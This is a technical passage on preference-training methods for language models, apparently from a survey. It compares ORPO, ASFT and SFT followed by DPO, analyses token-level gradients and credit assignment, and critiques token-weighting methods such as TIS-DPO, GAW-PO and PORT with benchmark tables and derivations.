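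Hong and colleagues argued that adding a mild penalty on rejected responses is enough to turn SFT into preference training. They based the penalty on odds rather than plain probabilities because penalizing rejected responses too strongly could harm a model that has not yet adapted to the task.

The ORPO paper's most striking comparisons used weak baselines. With Phi-2, a model of 2.7 billion parameters, ORPO won 6.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 0.8% for SFT followed by DPO. With Llama-2 7B, the two-stage baseline produced outputs that could not be evaluated. The paper presents this as support for ORPO, but DPO has worked well on other models of that size, so a badly tuned baseline is a more likely explanation.

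Zephyr-β, a Mistral 7B model trained with SFT and then DPO, is a stronger baseline. It scored 11.0%, while ORPO reached 11.3% on the same base model and 12.2% with a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. The standard errors are about 1 point, so ORPO matched the two-stage model but did not clearly beat it. In smaller experiments on Anthropic-HH, ORPO's win rate against DPO, as scored by a reward model, was 41.7% at 125 million parameters and 70.9% at 1.3 billion.

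Wang and colleagues trained ASFT from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through SFT, so their results are not a test of the one-stage idea. ASFT scored 32.5% on Arena-Hard and DPO scored 31.8%, a small difference on a benchmark of 500 queries.

Both papers also report lower resource use. ORPO needs half as many forward passes per batch as DPO, and ASFT cut training time by 13% and peak memory by 16.7%. But these reductions come from dropping the reference model, and a two-stage version of either loss has them too.

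### One stage against two

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the options directly on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained only on UltraFeedback, using its chosen responses as the SFT data, so that the separate SFT stage would not add new knowledge. ORPO and ASFT had no adjustable β in this experiment. The table shows win rates in per cent.

| Start | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
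| Base model | SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Base model | ORPO with SFT term | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| After SFT | ORPO with SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| After SFT | ORPO without SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| Base model | ASFT with SFT term | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| After SFT | ASFT with SFT term | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| After SFT | ASFT without SFT term | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

They conclude that a separate SFT stage improves both losses, but in their table, adding the stage while keeping the SFT term in the loss did not help. It lowered ASFT's score on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.1 points. Removing the term after SFT then raised ORPO's score by 10.7 points and ASFT's by 5.0. The standard error of each score is below 0.9, so both gains are clear. ORPO's larger gain is also consistent with the response weights, which change more for ORPO than for ASFT when the term is removed.

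The supervised term may do harm because it trains the model again on responses it has already learned to imitate. Adam keeps the overall step about the same size, so a larger imitation gradient leaves less of each step for separating the chosen response from the rejected one. Imitation alone works poorly on this dataset, scoring only 6.7%.

Several other things differed between the rows:

- **Learning rate.** The search covered 6 × 10^−6 to 10^−5 from the base model and 5 × 10^−7 to 10^−6 after SFT. The best one-stage rates were 10^−5 for ORPO and 6 × 10^−6 for ASFT. After SFT, the best rate without the term was 5 × 10^−7 for both, 12 to 20 times lower. With the term, it was 10^−6 for ORPO and 7 × 10^−7 for ASFT.
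- **Passes over the data.** The one-stage runs made one or two passes over the pairs and did best with two. The two-stage runs made one pass over the chosen responses, at a rate of 6 × 10^−6, and one over the pairs. The budgets are similar, but the best one-stage models saw each rejected response twice.
- **Tuning.** Gorbatovski and colleagues describe a search over λ, from 0.1 to 1, only for the runs from the base model, where 1 worked best. They do not state DPO's settings.

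Five of the six best learning rates for ORPO and ASFT were at the edge of the range searched, so a wider search might have improved almost any result. For example, ORPO with the SFT term did best at the highest rate searched both times. A wider search is unlikely to eliminate a gap of 10 points, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

### How much SFT data is needed

The comparison above leaves out a base model trained on the preference term alone, but a second experiment includes one. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained seven SFT models from Llama 3.1 8B, using between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's 207,865 training conversations. They then applied eight tuned losses, all without SFT terms, to these models and to the base model.

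Every loss worked much better after a little SFT than when applied directly to the base model, so some SFT is needed, either before the preference loss or within it. SFT on 5 to 10% of UltraChat was enough to reach at least 95% of the score obtained with the full dataset. That is about 10,000 to 21,000 conversations, or 80 to 160 training steps at a batch size of 128. This was measured only on AlpacaEval 2 and may not hold for tasks where SFT teaches new skills.

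The runs with little or no SFT used the settings that worked best after the full SFT stage, so their scores may be too low. The base model in particular would probably need the higher learning rates used in the one-stage runs.

With 1 to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did best. Both use a reference model, but this cannot fully explain their results, because at 3% ASFT, which has no reference model, beat APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO, which all have one.

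### Keeping the term for reasoning

A chosen response in UltraFeedback is only the better of two, whereas in mathematics or programming a checker can establish that it is correct. Yuan and colleagues name these tasks, and imitation of a stronger model, as cases where the chosen response's likelihood should rise. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) goes further and calls relative ranking unsuitable for reasoning, because DPO can lower its loss by making the wrong answer less likely without making the right one more likely. In the paper's DPO runs, the chosen responses' rewards no longer grew steadily late in training.

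Developers of reasoning models do keep the SFT term. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025) adds a weighted SFT loss to DPO to stabilise training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Iterative RPO, which is unrelated to Sun and colleagues' RPO. In Iterative RPO, a model writes several solutions, a checker sorts them into correct and incorrect, and the model trains on the resulting pairs with DPO plus an SFT term. The cycle then repeats with new solutions.

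The guide's explanation is that DPO teaches a model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones but not necessarily to produce them, since the chosen solution may be very unlike what the model would write. In Iterative RPO, though, the model wrote the chosen solution itself. The SFT term also uses the same gradient s_w as DPO, so it can only increase the weight on that gradient, not teach the model in a different way.

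Suppose both responses are freshly sampled from the current model, and let P be the probability that the model solves a given problem. If y_w is a random correct solution, the average of s_w is the gradient of log P. If y_l is a random incorrect one, the average of s_l is the gradient of log(1 − P). DPO's first step follows s_w − s_l, which on average is the gradient of log(P/(1 − P)), or 1/(1 − P) times the gradient of log P. On each problem, the SFT term and DPO therefore have the same average direction, and both make correct solutions more likely. Adding the SFT term mainly gives more weight to problems the model usually fails.

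This agreement lasts only while the samples represent what the model would write. As training moves the model away from them, DPO can start to lower the likelihood of both solutions, while the SFT term keeps raising the likelihood of the correct one. The case for the SFT term is therefore strongest when a model trains for a long time on the same pairs, and weaker when new pairs are collected often.

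The results do not show that reasoning requires the supervised term. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics experiments, DPO without the term raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 22.2% after SFT to 30.2%, but they did not test DPO with it. Wang and colleagues found that ASFT made more errors on mathematics, and suggested that preference training may fail to raise the likelihood of the chosen answers. This explanation is odd for ASFT because its weight on the chosen response never falls.

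Cho and colleagues warn that an SFT term with a fixed coefficient comes to dominate as DPO's weight shrinks, which increases the risk of overfitting. The guide suggests a coefficient of 1, but its effect depends on whether the SFT loss is summed or averaged over tokens. With β = 0.1, summing gives the starting weight ratio of 21 calculated earlier, while averaging over a chosen response of 200 tokens gives a ratio of only 1.1.

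## How one response's weight is spread over its tokens

A loss on whole responses has one weight for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its likelihood gradient is also a sum, and the weight multiplies every term equally:

d_w s_w = d_w ∇log π(y_1 | x) + d_w ∇log π(y_2 | x, y_1) + …

The tokens still contribute very unequally, because their gradients differ in size and direction.

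### The gradient of a single token

Let u_i be the logit of token i at some position and p_i its softmax probability. If the response has token y there, the token's log-probability is

log p_y = u_y − log Σ exp(u_j)

The derivative of the last term with respect to u_i is p_i, so the derivative of log p_y is 1 − p_y with respect to the token's own logit and −p_i with respect to every other logit. The gradient is therefore the one-hot vector for y (1 at y and 0 everywhere else) minus the predicted distribution.

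*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of this vector by summing the absolute values of its entries, which gives 2(1 − p_y). A token to which the model gives a probability near 1 contributes almost nothing, while one with a probability near 0 contributes nearly 2.

Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01. The last column of the table shows how much each token's log-probability rises after a small step along its own logit gradient, in units of the step size. The rise is calculated as (1 − p)², on the assumption that the remaining probability at each position is divided among many tokens.

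| Probability | Size of gradient | Share of total | Rise in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.7% | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 33.3% | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 66.0% | 0.98 |

All three tokens have the same weight in the loss, but the third token's log-probability moves almost 10,000 times as far as the first's. In a full model, the parameter gradient also depends on how strongly each parameter affects the logits, so 2(1 − p) is only a guide to a token's influence.

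Training changes these gradient sizes in opposite directions for the two responses. If a chosen and a rejected token both start at a probability of 0.5, both gradients have size 1. Once training has moved the chosen token to 0.7 and the rejected one to 0.3, the sizes are 0.6 and 1.4. DPO's two weights stay equal, so the rejected token's weighted gradient grows relative to the chosen token's. This may be one reason the rejected response's gradient is often larger.

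### Surprising tokens in real responses

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured the norm of each token's gradient in Llama 3 8B during SimPO training. In ten sampled chosen sentences and ten rejected ones, most tokens had small gradients and a few had very large ones. Throughout training, a token's gradient norm had a strong negative rank correlation with its probability in both chosen and rejected responses. The same patterns appeared under DPO.

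They then divided each response's tokens into those above and those below its average token probability. The below-average tokens had consistently larger gradients and made up about 40% of all tokens at the start of training. By the end, their share was 45% for Mistral 7B and 49% for Llama 3 8B. Those runs trained only on the below-average tokens, so the increase may not carry over to ordinary SimPO or DPO.

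Yoon and colleagues explain the correlation by writing the gradient of log p as the gradient of p, divided by p, so that a small p makes the result large. But the gradient of p with respect to the logits is p times the difference between the one-hot vector and the distribution. The two factors of p cancel, as x_1 did in Feng and colleagues' argument, leaving a gradient of size 2(1 − p). At the logits, a token with a probability of 0.01 therefore counts only about twice as much as one at 0.5, not 50 times as much, as dividing by p would suggest. The weights differ greatly only between tokens the model predicts confidently and all the others.

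In one of their examples, the model must sort five numbers in descending order and name the first. The rejected response gives the wrong final answer, "1", and that token has below-average probability. The model writes the number 22 as two tokens, and the first digit may be uncertain while the second is easy to predict. The improbable "1" is also the token that makes the answer wrong, but the gradient formula doesn't guarantee such a match. An unusual synonym has as large a gradient as an equally improbable error.

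The evidence on position is mixed. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that token probabilities rise along a response to about 0.9, where the logit gradient has a size of only 0.2. They also compared three instruction-tuned models with versions further trained by DPO, and found that the KL divergence between each model and its DPO version was largest at the early tokens and gradually declined.

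Shao and colleagues infer that most of the benefit of preference training comes from the first tokens. However, the divergence shows where the predictions changed, not which changes improved the answers. Later predictions also have less room to change. If both versions of the model give the same token a probability of about 0.9, the divergence between them is small.

In contrast, Yoon and colleagues found that tokens with below-average probability were spread almost evenly over the response. If probabilities rose steadily, these tokens would cluster near the beginning. The two findings are compatible if most of the rise happens within the first few tokens, which are a small part of a long response.

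Which tokens are most important also changes during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked how much each token contributes to the implicit reward. The ranking gradually approached its final order, but the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints had limited overlap with the final top 20%. In a separate run that learned a credit for each token, the overlap between the early and final top 20% was 33.6%, compared with 20% expected by chance. Important tokens selected at the start could therefore be out of date for much of the run.

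### Longer responses

A longer response has more terms in its gradient, one for each token. The norm of their sum would grow in proportion to the number of tokens if all the token gradients pointed the same way, and with the square root of that number if their directions were unrelated. If the tokens were equally predictable, the gradient of a 300-token response would have a norm between 1.7 and 3 times that of a 100-token response.

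DPO does not compensate for this. When the two responses have equal weights, the longer one's gradient changes its own log-probability 3 to 9 times as much as the shorter one's does, because the change depends on the squared gradient norm. The longer response's gradient can therefore move the shorter one's likelihood in the wrong direction, lowering it if the shorter response is the chosen one and raising it if it is the rejected one.

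A long answer full of standard phrases may contribute less than a short, unusual one, because predictable tokens have smaller logit gradients. The logit gradients of 300 tokens with a probability of 0.9 have a total size of 60, while those of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 total 100.

### Two responses that differ in one token

Yuan and colleagues proved what one DPO step does to two responses of equal length that differ only in a single token in the middle. Their theorem treats the logits at each position as free parameters, with no network behind them. DPO follows the chosen gradient minus the rejected one, so the result depends on what cancels at each position:

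- **Before the difference**, both the token and its context are the same in the two responses. The gradients are identical and cancel, so the probabilities stay the same.
- **At the difference**, the context is still the same, so the predicted distributions cancel. This leaves the one-hot vector of the chosen token minus that of the rejected token. If their probabilities are p_w and p_l, the chosen log-probability changes by 1 − p_w + p_l and the rejected one by −(1 + p_w − p_l), in units of the step size. The first can never be negative and the second can never be positive.
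- **After the difference**, the tokens are the same but their contexts are not. The one-hot vectors cancel, leaving the distribution predicted after the rejected token minus the one predicted after the chosen token. The step pushes the model towards what it would predict in the rejected response.

(The theorem as printed swaps p_w and p_l in the formula for the chosen token, but the proof has them the right way round.)

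For the last part, the theorem assumes that each token in the shared ending is at least as probable in the chosen response as in the rejected one, and that every alternative to that token is at most as probable. Under this assumption, the log-probability of each shared token in the chosen response's ending falls or stays the same.

Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected token 0.3. Each token in the shared ending has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen token and 0.6 after the rejected one, with the remaining probability on a single alternative token.

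| Part of the response | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Each token before the difference | 0 | 0 |
| The differing token | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Each token after the difference | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Whole response, 5 tokens after | +0.6 | −2.3 |
| Whole response, 50 tokens after | −2.1 | −13.1 |

When more than 15 tokens follow the difference, the chosen response as a whole becomes less likely, but the decisive token becomes more likely by the same amount however long the ending is. A fall in the chosen response's likelihood therefore does not by itself show that the model has become less likely to make the right choice. Its predictions for the tokens after that choice may instead have become less certain.

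In the last row, the margin grows by 11, but only 2 of that comes from the token that distinguishes the responses. The other 9 comes from lowering the probability of words that appear in both. Both changes reduce DPO's loss, because it depends only on the total margin.

The proof also applies the chosen and rejected gradients to the same logits after the responses diverge, which assumes that whatever the model learns after the rejected token applies fully after the chosen one. Without transfer between these contexts, the shared ending would become more likely in the chosen response and less likely in the rejected one. If a fraction κ of each update transfers, the change per shared token in the chosen response is 0.02 − 0.08κ in this example, which is negative once κ exceeds one quarter. Contexts that differ by one token probably produce similar internal states in a real network, so a fraction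 above one quarter is plausible. The theorem leaves out transfer between different positions.

The result also depends on whether the shared tokens are more predictable after the chosen token or the rejected one. If they had a probability of 0.6 after the chosen token and 0.9 after the rejected one, their log-probabilities would rise by 0.24 in the chosen response and by 0.06 in the rejected one. Near-identical pairs therefore tend to make the two likelihoods move together, but not always downwards. The assumption that the shared tokens are more predictable after the chosen token is most plausible when the rejected token is an error that makes the following text less coherent.

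Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had made the same assumption in *Smaug* (2024), which introduced DPOP. According to Yuan and colleagues, *Smaug* reports that DPO lowers the chosen likelihood when the two responses have a small edit distance, meaning that few changes would turn one into the other. By the theorem, the length of the shared text after the difference also matters, so a one-word correction near the start of a long answer is riskier than the same correction at the end.

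When DPOP's penalty is active, it raises the weight on every chosen token, including those before the point where the two responses differ. This can restore the probability of the shared ending, but it also trains the model on the earlier tokens, whose probabilities the original DPO step would not have changed.

### The sentiment experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested these predictions with the GPT-2 sentiment experiment described earlier. They ran SFT before DPO and compared four response formats. In each format, the rejected response was identical to the chosen one except that it had the opposite label. The table gives the chosen response for a positive tweet and the results for the three formats whose likelihoods they tracked.

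| Format | Chosen response | Chosen likelihood | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. | rises | soon negative, and stays so |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. | falls | positive |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | falls further | higher |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. | – | measured token by token |

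A separate theorem covers single-token responses. If training updates only the last layer and the model gives M tokens equal probability, the cosine between the gradients for any two of them is −1/(M − 1). The cosine is −1 with two possible tokens and about −0.01 with 100. In both cases, DPO raises the chosen token's likelihood and lowers the rejected one's.

For one pair in the fourth format, Yuan and colleagues compared the gradient of each chosen token with that of each rejected token. The cosine similarity between the gradients of "positive" and "negative" was below zero. For identical tokens at the same position, it was much higher, and in some cases close to 1. They conclude that the contrasting words reduce the entanglement between the chosen and rejected gradients, while the identical words increase it.

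Part of this pattern is true by construction. The words "It has a" come before the responses differ, so they have the same context, and therefore the same gradients, in both. Their cosine is exactly 1, and they cancel out of the DPO step. Only the words after the label can provide evidence for the theorem's claim about the shared ending.

Cosines also don't measure the size of the gradients. The ending is the same in every response, so SFT may have trained the model to predict it almost with certainty. If the model gave each word in the ending a probability of 0.999 after the chosen label and 0.998 after the rejected one, the loss per shared token in the earlier example would shrink from 0.06 to 0.000002. Losses that small, over a few words, could not outweigh the rise in the label's probability.

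This would explain why the measured inner products were too small to predict the fall in the chosen likelihood. It would also mean that the effect the theorem describes is not the main cause of the fall, though the theorem correctly predicts that a longer ending makes the fall larger.

### Shared tokens in ordinary pairs

The two responses in most preference pairs are written separately, but they still share many tokens. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in two datasets. In Anthropic-HH, 69 vocabulary items, mostly function words and punctuation, made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the overlap between chosen and rejected responses. In a version of UltraFeedback with responses from Llama 3, the 50 to 53 most frequent items made up 36 to 41% of the tokens and 47 to 52% of the overlap.

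The count treats a token as shared if it appears anywhere in both responses. A comma in the first sentence of one response can match a comma in the last sentence of the other, even if their contexts have little in common. The single-difference theorem concerns the same token in nearly the same context, so these percentages probably overstate how much of the shared text causes entanglement.

Saini and colleagues also measured gradients at several DPO checkpoints. Leaving out the terms for frequent tokens lowered the average cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients at every checkpoint, which is consistent with the idea that common words entangle the responses. But they did not test removing random tokens instead, which might also lower the cosine because a sum of fewer terms is noisier.

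Their test of how much information about preferences the frequent tokens carry did include a random control. They had PairRM, a model trained to compare responses, score edited versions of pairs from Anthropic-HH, and checked its choices against the human labels.

| Text given to PairRM | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Complete responses | 67.8% |
| Without frequent tokens | 61.4% |
| Without the same number of random tokens | 56.7% |
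| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% |

Deleting tokens at random lowered agreement more than deleting the frequent tokens did, so the frequent ones carry less information about which answer is better. PairRM was not built to evaluate fragments, which may explain some of the drop in every edited version. Agreement was almost at chance when only the frequent tokens were kept, but a string of articles and commas would be hard for any judge to evaluate.

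Dutulescu and colleagues measured the interaction between the two responses more directly. For about 209,000 pairs, they computed two inner products for each rejected token's gradient in Olmo 3 7B, one with a gradient for the chosen response and one with an average chosen gradient for the whole dataset, and kept the larger value. They divided this value by the largest absolute value in the response and converted the result to a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 means no alignment, and lower scores mean that the token's gradient points in a similar direction to the chosen one.

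The average was 0.489, which corresponds to an inner product of about 4% of the largest in the response. Because the overlap between whole responses is a sum, an average of 4% over 300 rejected tokens adds up to about 13 times the contribution of the most strongly aligned or opposed token. Strong entanglement could therefore come from many slight alignments without any single token standing out.

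This estimate is uncertain because the method keeps the larger of two inner products, which biases the result towards alignment. It is also uncertain because the chosen gradient differs from DPO's. Dutulescu and colleagues rescaled its terms so that confident tokens would count about as much as surprising ones.

Their examples show that a token's identity is not enough to determine its effect. One rejected answer about the acidity of oxides uses the token "acid" to describe two compounds, one correctly and one incorrectly. The token's gradient was aligned with the chosen response where the description was correct and much less so where it was wrong, a difference that counting shared words would miss.

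These findings affect how developers should construct pairs. A rejected answer that differs from the chosen one only in its error isolates what the model should learn, but it also contains correct text that DPO pushes down. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number, and another returns the largest number but never anything below zero. The second isolates a subtler error, but it shares most of the correct solution's code, which DPO pushes down along with the mistake.

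They also found a benefit from selecting rejected responses that are less likely under the reference model, which supports the same conclusion, but it was small. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the candidates, 63.1% of sampled programs passed their tests with the less likely candidates as rejected responses, compared with 61.9% with the more likely ones. Likelihood is also only an indirect measure of similarity to the chosen response.

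Cai and colleagues also assigned the smaller models' wrong programs to unrelated prompts and then shuffled their code tokens. Training against this scrambled code still worked better than training against gibberish of the same length. So part of a rejected response's benefit must come from the kind of tokens it contains, even when no single position contrasts a right choice with a wrong one.

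## Giving tokens different weights

A preference label compares whole responses, even though one may be worse only because of a single wrong number. In reinforcement learning, credit assignment is the problem of tracing an outcome back to the choices that caused it. One group of researchers argues that DPO already does this for tokens. Others think it does so badly or not at all, so they add a weight for each token to the loss.

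### The argument that DPO already assigns credit

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats generation as a series of decisions. At step t, the model chooses the next token y_t given a prefix h_t, which is the prompt and the tokens so far. Each token has a reward R_t, which can be zero for every token except the last. Labellers' preferences between two responses follow the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the responses' total rewards.

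Let V(h) be the best expected future reward from prefix h, net of the KL penalty. It is zero once the response is complete. For the optimal model under the penalty,

β log(π_opt(y_t | h_t)/π_ref(y_t | h_t)) = R_t + V(h_(t+1)) − V(h_t)

The right-hand side is the token's own reward plus the change it makes to the value of the response so far. In reinforcement learning, this is called an advantage. When we add up the advantages over a response, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses have the same prompt, so that value drops out of the margin, just as Z(x) did in the original derivation, and we get the ordinary DPO loss.

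Suppose an answer can begin with token A or token B, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. It finishes correctly 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. The reward, given only at the end, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 1. The value is then 0.62 at the prompt, 0.93 after A and 0.16 after B.

| Response | First token | Rest of the answer | Total |
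|---|---|---|---|
| A, then correct | +0.31 | +0.07 | +0.38 |
| B, then wrong | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.62 |

The totals differ by 1, which equals the difference in reward, and 0.78 of that comes from the first token. The optimal model's log-ratios therefore assign most of the credit to the decisive choice, even though the reward comes only at the end.

### Objections

The formula describes the optimal model, but training fits only the difference between two sums of token log-ratios. A margin of 10 gives the same loss whether one token supplies all of it or 50 tokens supply 0.2 each. If the data fixed the log-ratio of every possible response to a prompt, it would also fix the token log-ratios, because the probabilities of whole responses determine the probability of each next token. But a typical dataset has only one pair per prompt. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determines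 how close the learned advantages are to the true ones.

The optimizer also influences how the margin is divided among tokens. In the earlier example of two responses that differed in one token and shared the next 50, 9 of the 11 points of margin from a DPO step came from the shared words. Training on other pairs can correct some of this imbalance. If a kind of error appears mostly in rejected responses, its penalties add up, while common words appear in both chosen and rejected responses, so their effects partly cancel. This is similar to estimating the prices of individual goods from the totals on many receipts, which works only if the combinations of goods vary enough.

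Even at the optimum, a token's log-ratio isn't its reward. If Φ is any function of the prefix h_t that is zero at the end of a response, adding Φ(h_(t+1)) − Φ(h_t) to each token's reward changes neither the preferences nor the optimal model. We therefore can't tell from either whether labellers cared about a token itself or about what it led to.

Log-ratios are also poor at marking correct tokens that the reference model already expects. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a token with a reference probability of 0.99 can have a log-ratio of at most about 0.01, however important it is. Log-ratios have no lower limit, so we should expect them to mark errors more clearly than essential correct steps.

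### Do token log-ratios locate errors?

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on TL;DR summaries and inspected its token log-ratios. In their main example, a Reddit user asks whether to negotiate a job offer of $38,000. They altered a correct summary so that the offer became $250,000 and the entry-level position became a management position. The altered words got low log-ratios, while most other words had similar values in both summaries. The second error got a low log-ratio even with the first error already in the preceding text.

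This is encouraging, but they inserted the errors themselves and judged the result by eye. A stronger test would use many responses with labelled errors and measure how often the wrong tokens have the lowest log-ratios. They call their findings early signs that need a larger study. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* goes further and calls token-level credit assignment by DPO "demonstrated".

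They also report an indirect test. If the optimal model's probabilities already include the value of what comes next, searching for likely responses should find good ones. They used beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable. With five beams, it raised win rates by 10 to 15% on 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 judging the responses. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell. Beam search can also improve models that never had preference training, so the gain is weak evidence that DPO assigned credit correctly.

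### What a token weight changes

Let g_t be the gradient of token t's log-probability. A token-weighted loss multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight ω_t before adding them up. If the weights are held constant during differentiation, the response's likelihood gradient s becomes

Σ ω_t g_t = ω_mean s + Σ (ω_t − ω_mean) g_t

where ω_mean is the average weight in the response. The first term only rescales the response's gradient, which a change to d_w or d_l could also do. The second term changes its direction.

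The weighted sum is not the log-ratio of two probability distributions over responses, so the derivation of DPO's optimum does not apply. Dutulescu and colleagues acknowledge this for their method and treat the weighted loss as a substitute without DPO's guarantee.

### Contrasted models, masks and importance scores

TIS-DPO (token-level importance sampling DPO) estimates the quality of each token with two extra language models, one more likely to produce good responses and the other bad ones. Developers can obtain these models by prompting, or by using DPO to train one on the original labels and the other on reversed labels. To weight a chosen token, TIS-DPO takes the log-ratio of the token's probabilities under the two models, limits it to between −0.5 and 1.5, and exponentiates the result. For a rejected token, it reverses the sign of the limited log-ratio before exponentiating. Before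 normalization, chosen weights range from 0.61 to 4.5 and rejected weights from 0.22 to 1.65.

When TIS-DPO uses trained models to estimate its weights, it relies on the claim that DPO's log-ratios identify good and bad tokens. If DPO assigns credit to the wrong tokens, the weights will contain the same error.

A mask sets some weights to zero. Yoon and colleagues' ConfPO keeps only tokens with below-average probability, and Saini and colleagues drop the most frequent vocabulary items. SparsePO (2024) instead learns during preference training to compute a sparse mask from the model's internal activations. A learned mask can lower the loss without changing the model's probabilities, a risk that fixed rules avoid. For example, if three tokens in the chosen response contribute +3, −1 and +2 to its score, masking the second raises the score from 4 to 5 and lowers the loss.

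TI-DPO (token-importance guided DPO) weights each token by how strongly it affects the model's output, measured by the norm of a gradient with respect to the token's input embedding. It combines this with a bell-shaped weighting by position. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that the norm has no sign, so it cannot show whether penalising a token would help or hurt the chosen response. AAO (ambiguity awareness optimization) gives less weight to tokens that closely match one in the other response. It compares input embeddings, which do not depend on context, so a wrong "2" in a calculation can match a correct "2" elsewhere.

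### GAW-PO

GAW-PO, the method that Dutulescu and colleagues propose, reduces the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients resemble those of chosen responses. The weight is the alignment score described earlier. If a_t is the larger of the token's inner products with the paired and the average chosen gradient, the weight is

ω_t = σ(−a_t / max|a|)

where the maximum is over the tokens of the same rejected response. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1. The method computes the weights once, from the SFT model, and keeps them fixed. This took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run.

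The fraction in GAW-PO's formula lies between −1 and 1, so every token's weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and no weight is more than about 2.7 times another. The paper describes conflicting tokens as having weights close to 1, which the formula cannot produce. The average weight is 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the penalty on rejected responses as a whole.

As with the token "acid" earlier, the weights seem to respond to context. The mark that opens a code block received a large weight when the prompt asked for only a JSON array, and a small weight when the prompt had no such rule. Like the salary example, these are a few illustrations and don't measure a detection rate.

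The table shows average scores for Olmo 3 7B over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, each averaged over three runs.

| Method | Learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 39.86 |
| KTO | 1 × 10^−6 | 40.29 |
| AAO | 2 × 10^−6 | 40.52 |
| SimPO | 2 × 10^−6 | 40.63 |
| IPO | 2 × 10^−6 | 40.66 |
| TI-DPO | 5 × 10^−6 | 40.91 |
| DPO | 2 × 10^−6 | 41.02 |
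| TIS-DPO | 2 × 10^−6 | 41.34 |
| GAW-PO | 1 × 10^−5 | 41.99 |

GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's, and both used a β of 0.1. In a separate experiment, Dutulescu and colleagues trained both methods at the higher rate and varied β from 0.2 to 0.002. The two performed similarly at the larger β values, so the difference in learning rate may explain much of GAW-PO's 0.97-point lead in the table.

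At smaller values of β, DPO did best near 0.02 and had lost almost all of its performance by 0.002, while GAW-PO kept improving and reached 47.82 at 0.002, higher than DPO at any β tested. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 0.003 was best for DPO on Llama 3.1 8B when they also tuned the learning rate, so a small β does not ruin DPO in general. DPO's collapse at 0.002 came from combining a small β with a high learning rate.

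The paper's most useful experiment separates the two effects of the weights. At β = 0.002, one control gave every rejected token the average weight of 0.489, and another drew each weight at random between 0 and 1.

| Benchmarks | GAW-PO | Uniform | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4) | 30.8 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Reasoning (2) | 66.6 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| Coding (3) | 54.8 | 48.8 | 44.7 |
| Question answering (2) | 52.5 | 51.4 | 51.3 |
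| All 11 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |

With a uniform weight, the loss is −log σ(β(r_w − 0.489 r_l)), which gives the chosen response about twice the weight of the rejected one. This change alone prevented most of DPO's collapse. Choosing the weights token by token added another 2.1 points, nearly four fifths of them from coding and none from mathematics.

The coding gain seems fragile. When GAW-PO replaced the average chosen gradient with the centres of two clusters, the average coding score fell to 49.4, close to the uniform control, but it recovered fully with four or eight clusters. If the gain came from aligning the weights with gradients, two clusters should not have done so much worse than a single average.

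The random control is also harsher than necessary, because its weights vary over a wider range than GAW-PO's. Shuffling GAW-PO's own weights within each response would better test whether they are assigned to the right tokens.

### PORT

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, use token weights to limit the damage from wrong labels. Their method pairs the tokens at each position t of the two responses. It ranks each token's probability among all tokens in the batch, giving percentile ranks F_w and F_l between 0 and 1. The weight for that position is

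ω_t = γ exp(−ρ(F_l − F_w))

where γ and ρ are constants unrelated to SimPO's γ and the cosine ρ. If the model finds the rejected token much more probable than the chosen one, PORT treats this as a sign of a wrong label and reduces the weight. (The caption of the paper's overview figure omits the minus sign, which would increase it.)

The rule follows only loosely from the theory behind it. Zhu and colleagues bound the bias that wrong labels add to the gradient, and find that a token's weight should fall as the probability of a wrong label times the token's gradient norm rises. Computing that norm for every token would take a lot of computation, so they use the rank gap instead. Across 8,752 tokens, the gap and the norm had a correlation of 0.45, so the gap accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the norm. The derivation also assumes that swapping the responses leaves the weight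 unchanged, but in the actual rule the swap changes the sign of the exponent.

Another problem with pairing tokens by position is that tokens at the same position may be unrelated once the two responses diverge. The fortieth token may be a comma in one response and the start of a name in the other, in which case their relative probabilities provide little information about the label.

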